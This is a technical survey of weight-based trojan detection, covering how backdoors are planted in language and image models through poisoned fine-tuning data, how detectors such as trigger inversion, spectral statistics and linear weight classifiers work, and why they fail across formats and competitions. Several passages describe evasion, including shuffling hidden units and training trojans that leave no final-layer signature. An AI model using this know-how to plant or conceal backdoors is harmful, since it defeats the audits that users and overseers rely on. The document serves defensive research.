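# Detecting trojans from model weights, and why detectors fail across fine-tuning formats and architectures

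## Trojans, model formats and what a weight-based detector decides

A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour hidden in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase in a text or a small patch in an image. The network behaves normally on other inputs. A weight-based trojan detector tries to identify such networks without running them. It takes a network's parameters, or weights, as input and returns a label or a score. These detectors often label nearly every model correctly when the models resemble the ones they were trained on, but can do no better than chance on models built another way.

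Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a trojaned language model as a rule with two branches. For an input x, an output y and a trigger T:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here p_b is the model's baseline behaviour and p_t is the behaviour the attacker wants. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces p_t. An attacker needs a high success rate and a p_b that looks like the behaviour of a clean model, since people are unlikely to deploy a model that performs badly.

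### A poisoned fine-tune

Most people who adapt a language model take an existing base model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a modest set of examples. Whoever controls those examples can plant a trojan in the fine-tuned model.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned a small open model to sort prompts into harmless ones and "prompt injections", texts that try to hijack an AI application. Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones in the training set. Each was a real injection labelled harmless, with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front (RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards). On 116 ordinary test prompts, the clean and poisoned classifiers both scored 95.7% and caught 91.7% of the injections. When the phrase was put in front of the injections, the poisoned classifier let all of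 them through, compared with 1.7% for the clean one.

Ordinary tests could not have shown the difference, because their prompts don't contain the phrase. Guessing does not help much either. Lelle's classifier also reacted to RFC numbers that were not in its training data (92% attack success), but citations of other standards bodies in the same form worked only 20% of the time. A tester who suspected "some kind of technical citation" and tried a few ISO standards could easily have judged it clean. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Its method found similar prompts, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the trojan. Triggers can hide more harmful behaviour in the same way. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant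 Number of Poison Samples*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The model still mostly refused when the trigger was missing or replaced with a similar-looking one.

Training data can implant a trojan even when no single example looks wrong. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to speak German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contain no German, and a model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. A model fine-tuned on the same lists mixed with 100,000 ordinary lists for other users answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the control prompts.

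### The defender's position

In practice the defender rarely has the data. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme, assume a buyer who receives a finished model from a third party and must decide whether to trust it. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, make the stricter assumption that the defender has the weights but doesn't know the trigger, the training data, the training settings or even the task. Lelle also gives the defender the base model, the stated task and the ability to run test inputs.

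When a detector labels a model "trojaned", it may mean that the model misbehaves on a trigger or that someone trained it on poisoned data. Lelle trained one classifier with only 5 poisoned examples, and the trigger had no effect on it. Lelle counts this as a failed attack and treats a low score as the right answer. Sun and colleagues label adapters in their benchmark as trojaned even when the attack is weak, on the grounds that an attack that rarely succeeds can still produce harmful text. Two accuracy figures are therefore comparable only if the labels mean the same thing. Reese and colleagues also found that a model with no trojan that consistently misclassifies some category is hard to tell from a trojaned one.

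### Three ways to look for a trojan

Reading weights requires the least from the defender, who needs no trigger and no test inputs. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces each fine-tune to 20 numbers computed from its weights. A simple classifier on those numbers labelled every held-out example correctly in three model families. However, the classifier has to be trained on models already known to be clean or backdoored, and it produces only a score, without a trigger phrase that someone could type in to confirm the result.

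Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to the trigger. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) states it as an optimisation problem: find the settings p of a trigger generator G that minimise the average of

L(M(G(x; p)), ŷ)

over clean inputs x, where M is the suspect model, ŷ the output the attacker is after, and L a loss that is small when the model produces ŷ. In words, one searches for the insertion that most reliably pushes every input towards the same wrong answer. With images, calculus helps, since a pixel can change by a tiny amount. Words cannot. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, put the number of candidate triggers of k tokens (words or word pieces) at about 30,000^k, which for three tokens is 27 trillion. The difficulty shows in *CSO-LLM* (2026), where older methods recovered a one-token trigger in some settings and fell furthest behind on the three-token "Tell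 me seriously".

Bullwinkel and colleagues narrow the search for the trigger by using what the model has memorised from its training data. They prompt the suspect model with the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, which often makes it reproduce its poisoned training examples, and then look for the trigger among the fragments that recur. The method found 36 of 41 trojans that produce a fixed sentence, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. Like weight reading, it needs only the model files, but it has to run the model.

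The remaining approach compares a model's outputs, either with those of a clean reference model or across different inputs. *BackFlush* (2026) gives a suspect model and a clean one the same artificial triggers and flags the suspect if its loss is lower, on the theory that a model with one trojan acquires another more easily. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) uses no reference model and feeds each output back in as the next input, which may eventually reveal a trigger. Lelle put 21 candidate phrases in front of test prompts and measured how far the most effective phrase stood out from the average. This measure caught all 30 poisoned classifiers in a test group and flagged none of the 4 clean ones, but it caught only 25 once Lelle removed the RFC phrases from the list. A statistic computed from the weights separated the whole group without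 any candidate phrases, which is the attraction of reading weights, at least when the models all come from one recipe.

### The formats

A language model's weights are mostly large matrices. If W₀ is one of these matrices in the base model and W′ is the same matrix after fine-tuning, the effective update is the difference ΔW = W′ − W₀, however the file stores it.

In a full fine-tune, training changes all or nearly all the weights directly, and the file contains

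W′ = W₀ + ΔW.

The file does not store the update separately. To recover it, an auditor has to know which base model was used and subtract that model's weights from those in the file.

An adapter is a small set of added parameters that changes a base model whose own weights stay frozen. The commonest kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), in which

ΔW = (α/r)BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k. The adapter's rank r is small, and the constant α sets the scale. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, the adapter stores about 131,000 numbers instead of the full update's 16.8 million. Only the product BA affects the model, so doubling B and halving A changes both stored matrices but leaves ΔW unchanged. A detector that reads the two factors separately can therefore give different results for the same update.

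Sun and colleagues cover four relatives of LoRA. LoRA+ keeps the product BA and merely trains B with a much higher learning rate than A. AdaLoRA writes the update as ΔW = PΛQ, where the diagonal matrix Λ lists the strengths of the update's main directions, and adjusts the rank from matrix to matrix during training. DoRA treats the length and the direction of each column separately:

W′ = m(W₀ + BA)/‖W₀ + BA‖,

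with the norm taken column by column and m holding the column lengths. Rescaling the columns of W₀ is itself a change to the weights, so DoRA's effective update generally has a much higher rank than BA does.

QLoRA is the relative most likely to mislead. It holds the frozen base model at 4-bit precision during training, to save memory, and trains an ordinary LoRA adapter on top. The adapter itself stays at 16 bits. A quantised checkpoint is something else: a model file whose own weights, the fine-tuned ones included, someone has rounded to low precision. In the simplest scheme, with step size s, the file contains

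Q(W′) = s · round(W′/s),

and subtracting the base gives ΔW + E, where E is the rounding error. Suppose the step is 0.01 and fine-tuning adds 0.001 to a weight. If the weight goes from 0.123 to 0.124, both values round to 0.12 and the change disappears. If it goes from 0.1245 to 0.1255, the rounded values are 0.12 and 0.13, and the change is now ten times too large. Nothing of the sort happens to a QLoRA adapter, whose B and A never pass through the rounding. A detector's success on QLoRA adapters is therefore no evidence at all about quantised checkpoints.

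A merged model combines several fine-tunes of one base:

W′ = W₀ + λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂ + … + λₙΔWₙ.

Plain averaging sets every λ to 1/n. If only ΔW₁ carries a trojan, the file holds a scaled-down copy of it mixed with the other updates, and the auditor sees only the sum. (Practitioners also speak of "merging" when they add a single adapter into its base. That changes the storage and leaves ΔW the same, apart from rounding.)

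### Singular values

Many detectors summarise ΔW by its singular values. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which takes one input direction, stretches it by some factor and sends it to one output direction. These factors are the singular values, and the full list is the spectrum. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, so a LoRA update with r = 16 has at most 16. Two updates with singular values (5, 0) and (4, 3) have the same overall size, since 5² = 4² + 3², but the first is concentrated in one direction, which a detector can look for. Reese and colleagues note that an attacker can shuffle a network's neurons. Shuffling the rows and columns of a matrix doesn't change its singular values.

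### Scores, thresholds and AUC

A detector usually returns a score, and a model counts as trojaned if its score is above a chosen threshold. Calibration means choosing that threshold using models already known to be trojaned or clean. The true positive rate is the share of trojaned models above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models above it. AUC, the area under the curve that plots the first rate against the second, does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random trojaned model scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

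For example, a detector might score three clean and three trojaned models and flag any that score above 0.5. The six models form nine clean–trojaned pairs, and AUC is the fraction of those pairs in which the trojaned model gets the higher score.

| Case | Clean scores | Trojaned scores | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar format | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 100% | 1 |
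| All scores lower | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 50% | 1 |
| All scores higher | 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 50% | 1 |
| Order reversed | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 50% | 0 |

If the clean model at 0.30 in the top row had scored 0.65 instead, one of the nine pairs would be in the wrong order and the AUC would be 8/9, or 0.89. A high AUC on a small set can be due to chance. With three models of each kind, random scores produce a perfect AUC one time in twenty.

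The cases in the two middle rows both occur in practice. Lelle calibrated a weight statistic on adapters of rank 16, then trained six more at rank 8 and six at rank 32. The AUC was 1.000 at every rank, but the rank-16 threshold missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Sun and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained a detector on trojans triggered by a biblical writing style and tested it on trojans triggered by sentence structure. Accuracy was 50% but AUC was 0.849, so the scores still carried a good deal of information that was lost when the threshold was applied.

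The bottom row also comes from their detector. After training on LoRA adapters, it scored 50% on AdaLoRA adapters, with an AUC of 0.000, averaged over three training runs. An AUC of 0 means that every clean adapter scored above every trojaned one, so anyone who knew this could reverse the scores and have a perfect detector.

An auditor who has only clean models in the new format can set the threshold just above the highest clean score. This corrects every error in the two middle rows of the table. In the bottom row, it gives a threshold a little over 0.40, at which the detector raises no false alarms but misses three trojans, and the auditor can't tell from the calibration that anything is wrong.

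## How detectors read a full set of weights

The detectors in this section are given all of a network's weights. Most were developed on image classifiers, where a typical trojan makes the network assign every image containing the trigger to one category, the target class. The simplest method examines a single layer and needs no training examples. Linear weight classification can use every weight in the network, but it needs dozens of models already labelled clean or trojaned.

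### Final-layer signatures

The last layer of a classifier turns a list of features z into one score per class. Class i gets the score

s_i = W_i · z + b_i,

where W_i is the row of the final weight matrix that belongs to class i and b_i is a constant, the bias. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, argue that a trojan leaves a mark on the row of its target class. Their argument starts from the way training updates these rows. One training step with learning rate η changes row i as follows:

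W_i ← W_i + η · E[(y_i − p_i) z].

Here y_i is 1 if the example is labelled i and 0 otherwise, p_i is the probability the network currently gives class i, and E is the average over training examples. The difference y_i − p_i is positive only for examples labelled i. In most networks the features z come from a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so none of them are negative. Each row therefore grows with the features of its own class and shrinks with those of all the others.

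Poisoned examples change this for one row. Suppose a stop sign has the features (2, 1, 0) and a sticker used as the trigger adds 1 to the third. The attacker labels the image "speed limit", and the network currently gives that class a probability of 0.1. The training step adds 0.9η × (2, 1, 1) to the speed-limit row, and most of that comes from the stop sign. Because the trigger has to work on images of every class, the target row collects positive weight from the features of every class, and its average should end up above those of the other rows.

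To test for this, Fields and colleagues average each row and apply Dixon's Q-test, which checks a small sample for a single outlier:

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest).

With eight classes, a Q above 0.468 marks an outlier at 90% confidence. In the made-up example below, a trojan adds the same amount to one class's row average, first the class with the highest average and then the class with the lowest.

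| Network | Row averages for classes A to H, in thousandths | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −3, −4 | 0.17 |
| Trojan adds 7 to class A | 9, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −3, −4 | 0.62 |
| Trojan adds 7 to class H | 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −3, 3 | 0.17 |

The test detects the trojan in class A but misses the one in class H. Fields and colleagues missed a trojan in the same way in a network that estimates people's ages. The trojan had raised the target row and lowered the others, as expected, but the target row had been unusually low to begin with. They could see this only because they had a clean counterpart for comparison.

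On 174 trojaned and 502 clean image classifiers, the test did well when the trigger was a small coloured polygon, missing 2% of those trojans and flagging 3.8% of the clean models at a threshold of 0.38. For triggers that alter the whole image like an Instagram filter, the paper gives two different rates of missed trojans at a 9% false positive rate, 2% in the text and 16% in the table. The higher figure fits better with the paper's observation that more of the filter models had low Q values.

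The Q-test did worse in a much larger retest. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran it on 1,200 trojaned and 210 clean image classifiers with 12 architectures, and chose the best threshold for each combination of architecture and dataset. On average, the test caught 64% of the trojans and flagged 11% of the clean models, but results varied widely. It made no errors on GoogLeNet networks that classify traffic signs, while on small networks that classify handwritten digits it caught 15% of the trojans and flagged 45% of the clean models.

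Yu and colleagues explain the spread by what a trojan actually needs. If the trigger changes the features from z to z + δ, the target class t must beat every other class j by some margin Δ:

(W_t − W_j) · (z + δ) + (b_t − b_j) > Δ.

Training can satisfy this by making the whole row W_t larger, which raises its average. It can also adjust only the few entries of W_t that line up with δ, or raise the bias b_t, and then the average may look ordinary. In one of their trojaned networks, the target row was unremarkable but the target class had the largest bias. They therefore compute 62 indicators for each class, including the row's variance, its length, its bias and its angle to the other rows. They combine these into one profile per network and flag a network whose profile differs too much from the average clean profile. This caught 97% of the trojans, with false alarms on 1% of the clean models.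 However, they used 160 clean and 864 trojaned models to choose the indicators and thresholds, whereas the Q-test can take its threshold from a printed table.

Comparing whole profiles also helps when a trojan has many targets. The Q-test checks for a single outlier, but an "all-to-all" trojan, which makes the model label each class as the next one, affects every row. Yu and colleagues detected all 120 all-to-all models they trained.

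An attacker who knows which weights a detector examines can avoid leaving a signature in them. Fields and colleagues added a penalty during training that kept the target row's average close to those of the other rows. This hid the trojan from the Q-test but lowered ordinary accuracy by about two percentage points. Yu and colleagues took the final layer from a clean network, froze it and trained the trojan into the earlier layers only. Their detector caught 12% of these trojans on one dataset and 2.5% on another, although the trojans' success rate also fell by 8 to 9 percentage points. A trojan therefore doesn't have to change the final layer. The signature also fails in language models of computer code, as a later section describes.

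### Statistics, histograms and singular values

Fields and colleagues trained networks to evade their test and found that this had kept the target row's average down by moving a large block of its weights to the same small negative value. The block is visible in a histogram of the row's weights but not in their average. This is a reason to compute many summaries of every layer and train a classifier to identify which of them matter.

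Reese and colleagues describe two such detectors from the TrojAI programme. A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) computes the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of the weights, along with measures of how lopsided their distribution is and how heavy its tails are. It does this for each layer and, where useful, for each channel. A team from Perspecta and Indiana University adds the largest singular values and two histograms per layer, one of the weights and one of their absolute values.

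Some of the features combine singular values into a single number. The stable rank, for instance, measures how many directions really matter in a matrix:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²,

where σ₁ is the largest singular value. The two spectra (5, 0) and (4, 3) from the previous section have stable ranks of 1 and 25/16, or about 1.56. Image networks add a complication, because their convolutional layers store weights in four-dimensional arrays, which a detector must first flatten into a matrix. Different ways of flattening give different singular values, though the same mean and histogram, so a detector has to flatten every model in the same way.

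The features then go to a classifier such as a random forest, in which many decision trees vote. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the average size of an image classifier's weight tensors (arrays of weights) predicted no better than chance whether it was trojaned, even though a trojaned model might be expected to have larger weights overall because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest that received the size of each tensor separately labelled 64% of held-out models correctly. The sizes therefore held some information about the trojan, but in a pattern across layers that nobody had predicted and that is hard to interpret.

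Detectors with richer feature sets do better. The ICSI detector's AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.99 over seven rounds of the TrojAI competition. When the team held the dataset and trigger type fixed, the detector did worse on larger models. Reese and colleagues suggest that a trojan can be spread over many tiny changes in a large network but requires a few big changes in a small one. They also offer the explanation that larger models yield more features, so a classifier needs more training examples to avoid overfitting.

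### Linear weight classification

Huster and colleagues treat each weight as a separate feature, which preserves the position information that summaries discard. They then look for a hyperplane (a flat boundary) that separates clean models from trojaned ones. T_j denotes the j-th tensor of a model. Their standard version is as follows.

1. Subtract the corresponding tensor of a reference model, normally the base model from which all the models in the set come:

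   T_j ← T_j − T_j^ref.

2. Divide each tensor by the standard deviation of its entries:

   T_j ← T_j / sd(T_j).

3. Select tensors. Train a small classifier on each tensor alone, measure its AUC on held-out models, and keep the 25 best tensors.

4. Flatten the remaining tensors into one long list of numbers:

   x = Flatten(T_1, …, T_25).

5. Select individual weights. For each position k, use the value at that position as a score, compute its AUC over the training models, and keep the 1,000 positions with the largest

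   σ_k = |AUC_k − 0.5|.

   The absolute value matters because a weight that is always lower in trojaned models is as useful as one that is always higher.

6. Fit a logistic regression to the 1,000 selected values. It gives each model a probability of being trojaned,

   p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · x + c))),

   and training chooses the coefficients a and the constant c to minimise

   −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

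   over the N training models, where y is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one. A further penalty keeps the coefficients small.

Selecting tensors before weights prevents the largest tensors from crowding out the rest. A language model may have a normalisation layer with 64 weights and an embedding matrix with 20 million, and the 64 may be more informative. With so many weights, some will also separate clean from trojaned models by chance. If 20 clean and 20 trojaned training models had ten million weights that carried no information, the best thousand would still have AUCs of about 0.85 or above, or 0.15 or below. This is one reason to judge the classifier on held-out models. Huster and colleagues found that they generally needed about 50 training models per architecture.

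Subtracting the reference matters because of the division that follows. On its own, it has no effect, since it moves all the models by the same amount and a boundary can move with them. Suppose the base weights have a standard deviation of 0.05, and two fine-tunes change them by amounts with standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.002. Without the subtraction, the detector divides both by about 0.05, so the second update still appears twice as large as the first. With the subtraction, it divides each update by its own standard deviation, which leaves the pattern of the changes. When Huster and colleagues left out the subtraction, AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.90 on a set of question-answering models. Leaving it out made no difference for game-playing agents trained from random weights, which have no common base to subtract.

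The method requires tensors to have the same sizes in every model, so each architecture needs its own classifier. Huster and colleagues also suspect that it works less well on networks with far more capacity than their task requires. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites this suspicion as a sign that some trojans may be altogether undetectable from weights.

### Permutation symmetry

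Comparing weight k across models makes sense only if position k has the same role in each of them. In a neural network it often doesn't. The units in a hidden layer have no natural order, and one can rearrange them without changing what the network computes. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write the rearrangement with a permutation matrix P, which shuffles the rows of whatever it multiplies:

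W₁′ = P W₁, b₁′ = P b₁, W₂′ = W₂ Pᵀ.

The first two equations reorder the units of a hidden layer, and the third reorders the next layer's weights so that they still meet the right units. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output, with all biases at zero:

W₁ = [2 −1; 0 3], W₂ = [1 5].

For the input (1, 1), the hidden units give 1 and 3, and the output is 1·1 + 5·3 = 16. Swapping the two units gives

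W₁′ = [0 3; 2 −1], W₂′ = [5 1].

The hidden units now give 3 and 1, and the output is 5·3 + 1·1 = 16 again. The output also stays the same for every other input. But the flattened weights have changed from (2, −1, 0, 3, 1, 5) to (0, 3, 2, −1, 5, 1), so every position now holds a different number.

This can make a linear classifier fail. Suppose clean networks of this shape have output weights (3, 3), and a trojan strengthens one unit and weakens the other. Trojaned networks then have weights (1, 5) or (5, 1), depending on which unit the trojan strengthens. The clean point lies exactly halfway between the two trojaned points, so no straight line can separate it from both, even though the difference in weights is large.

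Two units can be ordered in only two ways, but larger networks have far more equivalent arrangements. Ainsworth and colleagues put the number at about 10^3,498 for a network with three layers of 512 units, and at 10^55,109 for ResNet-50, a common image network.

### Sorting each tensor

To solve this, Huster and colleagues settled on flattening each tensor and sorting its entries. In the example, the trojaned output weights (1, 5) and (5, 1) both become (1, 5), while the clean ones stay at (3, 3). A threshold of 4 on the second number now separates them. The k-th feature is now the k-th smallest weight in the tensor rather than a particular connection, which makes the sorted list a very fine histogram.

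However, sorting discards information about which incoming weights go with which outgoing ones, as well as the order of the units. If W₁ stays the same and only the two output weights swap places, the network computes a different function. For the input (1, 1), it now gives 5·1 + 1·3 = 8 instead of 16, but its sorted tensors are the same as before.

Huster and colleagues measured the gain and the loss on two collections of image classifiers, and the TrojAI final report by Reese and colleagues includes the same results. In one collection, from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, every model started from its own random weights. The other collection came from a TrojAI round, and its models started from standard pretrained networks.

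| Architecture and dataset | Starting weights | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST (digits) | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 (objects) | Random | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 (objects) | Random | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Vision transformer, GTSRB (traffic signs) | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, Cityscapes (street scenes) | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
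| ResNet, Cityscapes | Pretrained | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, Cityscapes | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

For models trained from random weights, sorting turned near-chance results into useful ones. Huster and colleagues saw this effect again when they trained 400 networks from scratch on pictures of clothing, some fully connected and others convolutional. With sorting, 20 training models were enough for the detector to reach an AUC above 0.95. Sorting also helped when the trigger changed between training and testing. They trained the detector on networks with a watermark trigger and tested it on networks with a checkerboard trigger, then did the reverse. AUC was between 0.45 and 0.63 without sorting, and between 0.83 and 1.0 with it.

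The evidence that sorting harms fine-tuned models is weaker. On the competition's test set for the Cityscapes round, the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99, which is hard to reconcile with the drops in the table. But for the question-answering models, sorting lowered the test score from 0.97 to 0.81. Models trained from random starting weights don't always need sorting either. The CIFAR-100 networks didn't, and neither did the game-playing agents, on which the unsorted detector scored 1.00 in one round and 0.89 in another. This is possibly because inputs and outputs keep a fixed order even when hidden units don't, so the weights attached to them remain partly comparable across models.

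### Aligning units and building in the symmetry

A detector can also try to restore the order of a network's units instead of discarding it. To merge models, Ainsworth and colleagues rearrange the units of one network so that its weights match those of a reference network as closely as possible. Finding the best arrangement is computationally intractable for networks with more than two layers, but their approximate method handles one layer at a time and usually takes between seconds and a few minutes. Huster and colleagues tried aligning models before detection, as well as singular vectors and other ways of sorting, but none of these reliably beat sorting whole tensors.

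A detector can also be a neural network designed so that the order of the hidden units doesn't matter. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds one from layers that replace each weight with a combination of the weight itself, the averages of its row and column, the averages for the same units in the neighbouring layers, and the averages of whole tensors. The coefficients depend on the layer but not on the position within it, so shuffling the hidden units shuffles the results in the same way. A final averaging step then removes the order completely. Unlike sorting, this preserves the link between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, so the network can distinguish the two functions that give 16 and 8 above.

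Zhou and colleagues tested the design on a different task, predicting the accuracy of small image classifiers from their weights. They measured performance by rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Their network scored 0.934 on one collection of classifiers and 0.931 on another, compared with 0.915 and 0.843 for a predictor that used hand-made statistics.

*DeBUGCN* (Vartak, Hossain and Oates, 2025) detects trojans by treating a layer as a graph. Each unit is a node and each weight is a link between two nodes, so listing the units in another order doesn't change the graph. Each node carries summary statistics of its attached weights, such as their mean, extremes and a five-bin histogram. A graph network repeatedly combines each node's values with those of its neighbours, then labels the whole graph clean or trojaned.

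A team from SRI International built a more general invariant network for TrojAI and compared it with histograms on small networks that detect malicious PDF files. The invariant network, which reads the raw weights, reached an AUC of 0.80, against 0.67 for the histograms. On models for the same task, however, the ICSI team's longer list of hand-made statistics reached 0.99. The invariant network also needed more memory than a 24-gigabyte graphics card has to process ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, and matrices of that size are small for a language model.

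### Why the models' origin matters

The choice between these methods depends on whether the models share a source. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so a unit that detects wheels in the base model probably still detects them, at the same position, in each fine-tuned model. Reese and colleagues note that models fine-tuned from one source tend to stay in the same region of weight space, which makes their differences from the source informative. Sorting those differences would discard the correspondence between positions. Networks trained from separate random weights have no common source or unit order, so their positions are mostly noise.

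An attacker can make a fine-tune look unrelated to its base model by shuffling its hidden units after training. The model behaves exactly as before, but subtracting the base weights now leaves large differences almost everywhere. Using singular values doesn't solve this, because shuffling preserves those of the weight matrix itself but changes those of its difference from the base. An auditor who knows the base could first match the units back to it. That should be easier than aligning two independently trained networks, because most units in a fine-tune still closely resemble the originals.

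## What the trojan detection competitions measured

Most accuracy figures for detectors that read a full set of weights come from competitions. The organisers train hundreds or thousands of models, hide trojans in about half of them and ask teams to identify those models. This tests how well a detector recognises trojans in new models from a source that has already supplied labelled examples. An auditor who downloads a model from a stranger usually has no labelled examples from that source.

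### How a TrojAI round worked

The TrojAI programme started in 2020 under the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. According to Reese and colleagues, the test team trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans. The early rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds added text classifiers, question answering, object detection, malware detection, game-playing agents and finally language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The trojans changed with the tasks: in an object detector, a trojan can delete, move or add the box around an object, and in one of the games it makes the agent walk into lava that it normally avoids.

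A detection round had five steps.

1. The test team trained clean and trojaned models and kept those that passed its quality checks.
2. It split them into a training set, a test set and usually a holdout set, published the training models with their labels and kept the rest secret.
3. Each team built a detector and sent it to NIST as a self-contained software package. A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours.
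4. NIST ran the detector on the test models, on a machine with no network connection. For each model, the detector returned a probability that it was trojaned.
5. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard. It ran some detectors on the holdout models too, to check whether teams had tuned them to the test set.

The test was strict in that nobody outside the test team could inspect the test models, but in most rounds the training and test models came from the same generating process. A detector could score well by learning any difference this process left between clean and trojaned models, even one unrelated to the trojan. NIST cautions in *Results*, its guide to the leaderboard, that the "TrojAI leaderboard results do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality."

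The choice of metric also affected what teams worked on. The early rounds used cross-entropy, which penalises a detector by −log p on a trojaned model and −log(1 − p) on a clean one, where p is the probability it gave for a trojan. Answering 0.5 every time gives an average penalty of 0.69, and NIST set the target at half that. The penalty rises steeply for confident mistakes, from 2.3 for scoring a clean model 0.9 to 6.9 for scoring it 0.999. Teams soon learned to adjust their scores to reduce this penalty. In a round on PDF malware classifiers, one team submitted an entry that used only two scores, 0 and 0.92, and got the lowest cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, with an AUC of 0.958. Another of its entries, with unrounded scores, separated the models better (AUC 0.992) but had a cross-entropy of 0.244.

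TrojAI later made AUC its main metric. AUC ignores the threshold a detector uses, so it doesn't penalize a bad one. Reese and colleagues examined five of the better entries from a 2024 round on Windows malware classifiers, which had an average AUC of 0.72. Taken together, their verdicts were right for 83% of the trojaned models but only 28% of the clean ones, so anyone using these detectors without adjustment would have rejected most of the clean models.

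### Linear weight classification by round

Huster and colleagues entered their linear classifier in six rounds, using a standard version and six variants that changed or omitted preparation steps such as subtracting the base model or sorting the weights. The model sizes in the table are averages calculated from the storage totals that Reese and colleagues give.

| Round | Starting weights | Training models per architecture | Average model size | AUC, standard version | AUC, all seven versions | AUC, best other entry |
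|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | Pretrained | 72 | 149 MB | 0.96 | 0.90–0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | Pretrained | 96 | 145 MB | 0.99 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | Pretrained | 40 | 295 MB | 0.52 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.93 |
| 14, game-playing agents | Random | 119 | 0.3 MB | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | Pretrained | 40 | 572 MB | 0.97 | 0.81–0.97 | 0.99 |
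| 16, game-playing agents | Random | 111 | 69 MB | 0.89 | 0.81–0.89 | 1.00 |

In round 13, every version scored close to chance. The task and the pretrained starting weights can't be the whole reason, since round 10 also used object detection and pretrained weights, and the standard version scored 0.96 there. Round 13 had only 40 training models per architecture, fewer than the 50 or so that Huster and colleagues generally needed, but the AUC was 0.97 in round 15, which had no more. Model size doesn't explain the failure either, since the models in round 15 were nearly twice as large.

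Huster and colleagues point instead to the design of round 13, which was unusual because its training and test models had different distributions and different triggers. This mismatch is the most plausible explanation, although a single round can't prove it, and a shift may do more damage when training models are scarce. A new trigger alone doesn't always make a detector fail. In their experiment with pictures of clothing, the sorted version of the classifier still performed well when the trigger changed. In round 13, however, the sorted versions scored between 0.53 and 0.56, so sorting wasn't enough to handle the changes in that round.

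The weights in round 13 contained some usable information, since the ICSI team's summary statistics gave an AUC of 0.75. Perhaps coarse summaries depend less on the details of a trigger than individual weights do. The only method to exceed 0.8 was a form of trigger inversion, which depends less on the training models. The SRI team tried two other approaches that also ran the models on candidate triggers. One was based on how the weights would need to change in response to those inputs and scored 0.51. The other was based on which objects the model confused with which and scored 0.76.

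Results from the two rounds with game-playing agents fit a size effect. The models in round 16 were on average more than 200 times as large as those in round 14, and the AUC of the standard version fell from 1.00 to 0.89, though the best other entry still scored 1.00. But the game also changed to a randomised version of the lava world, so the drop may not be due to size.

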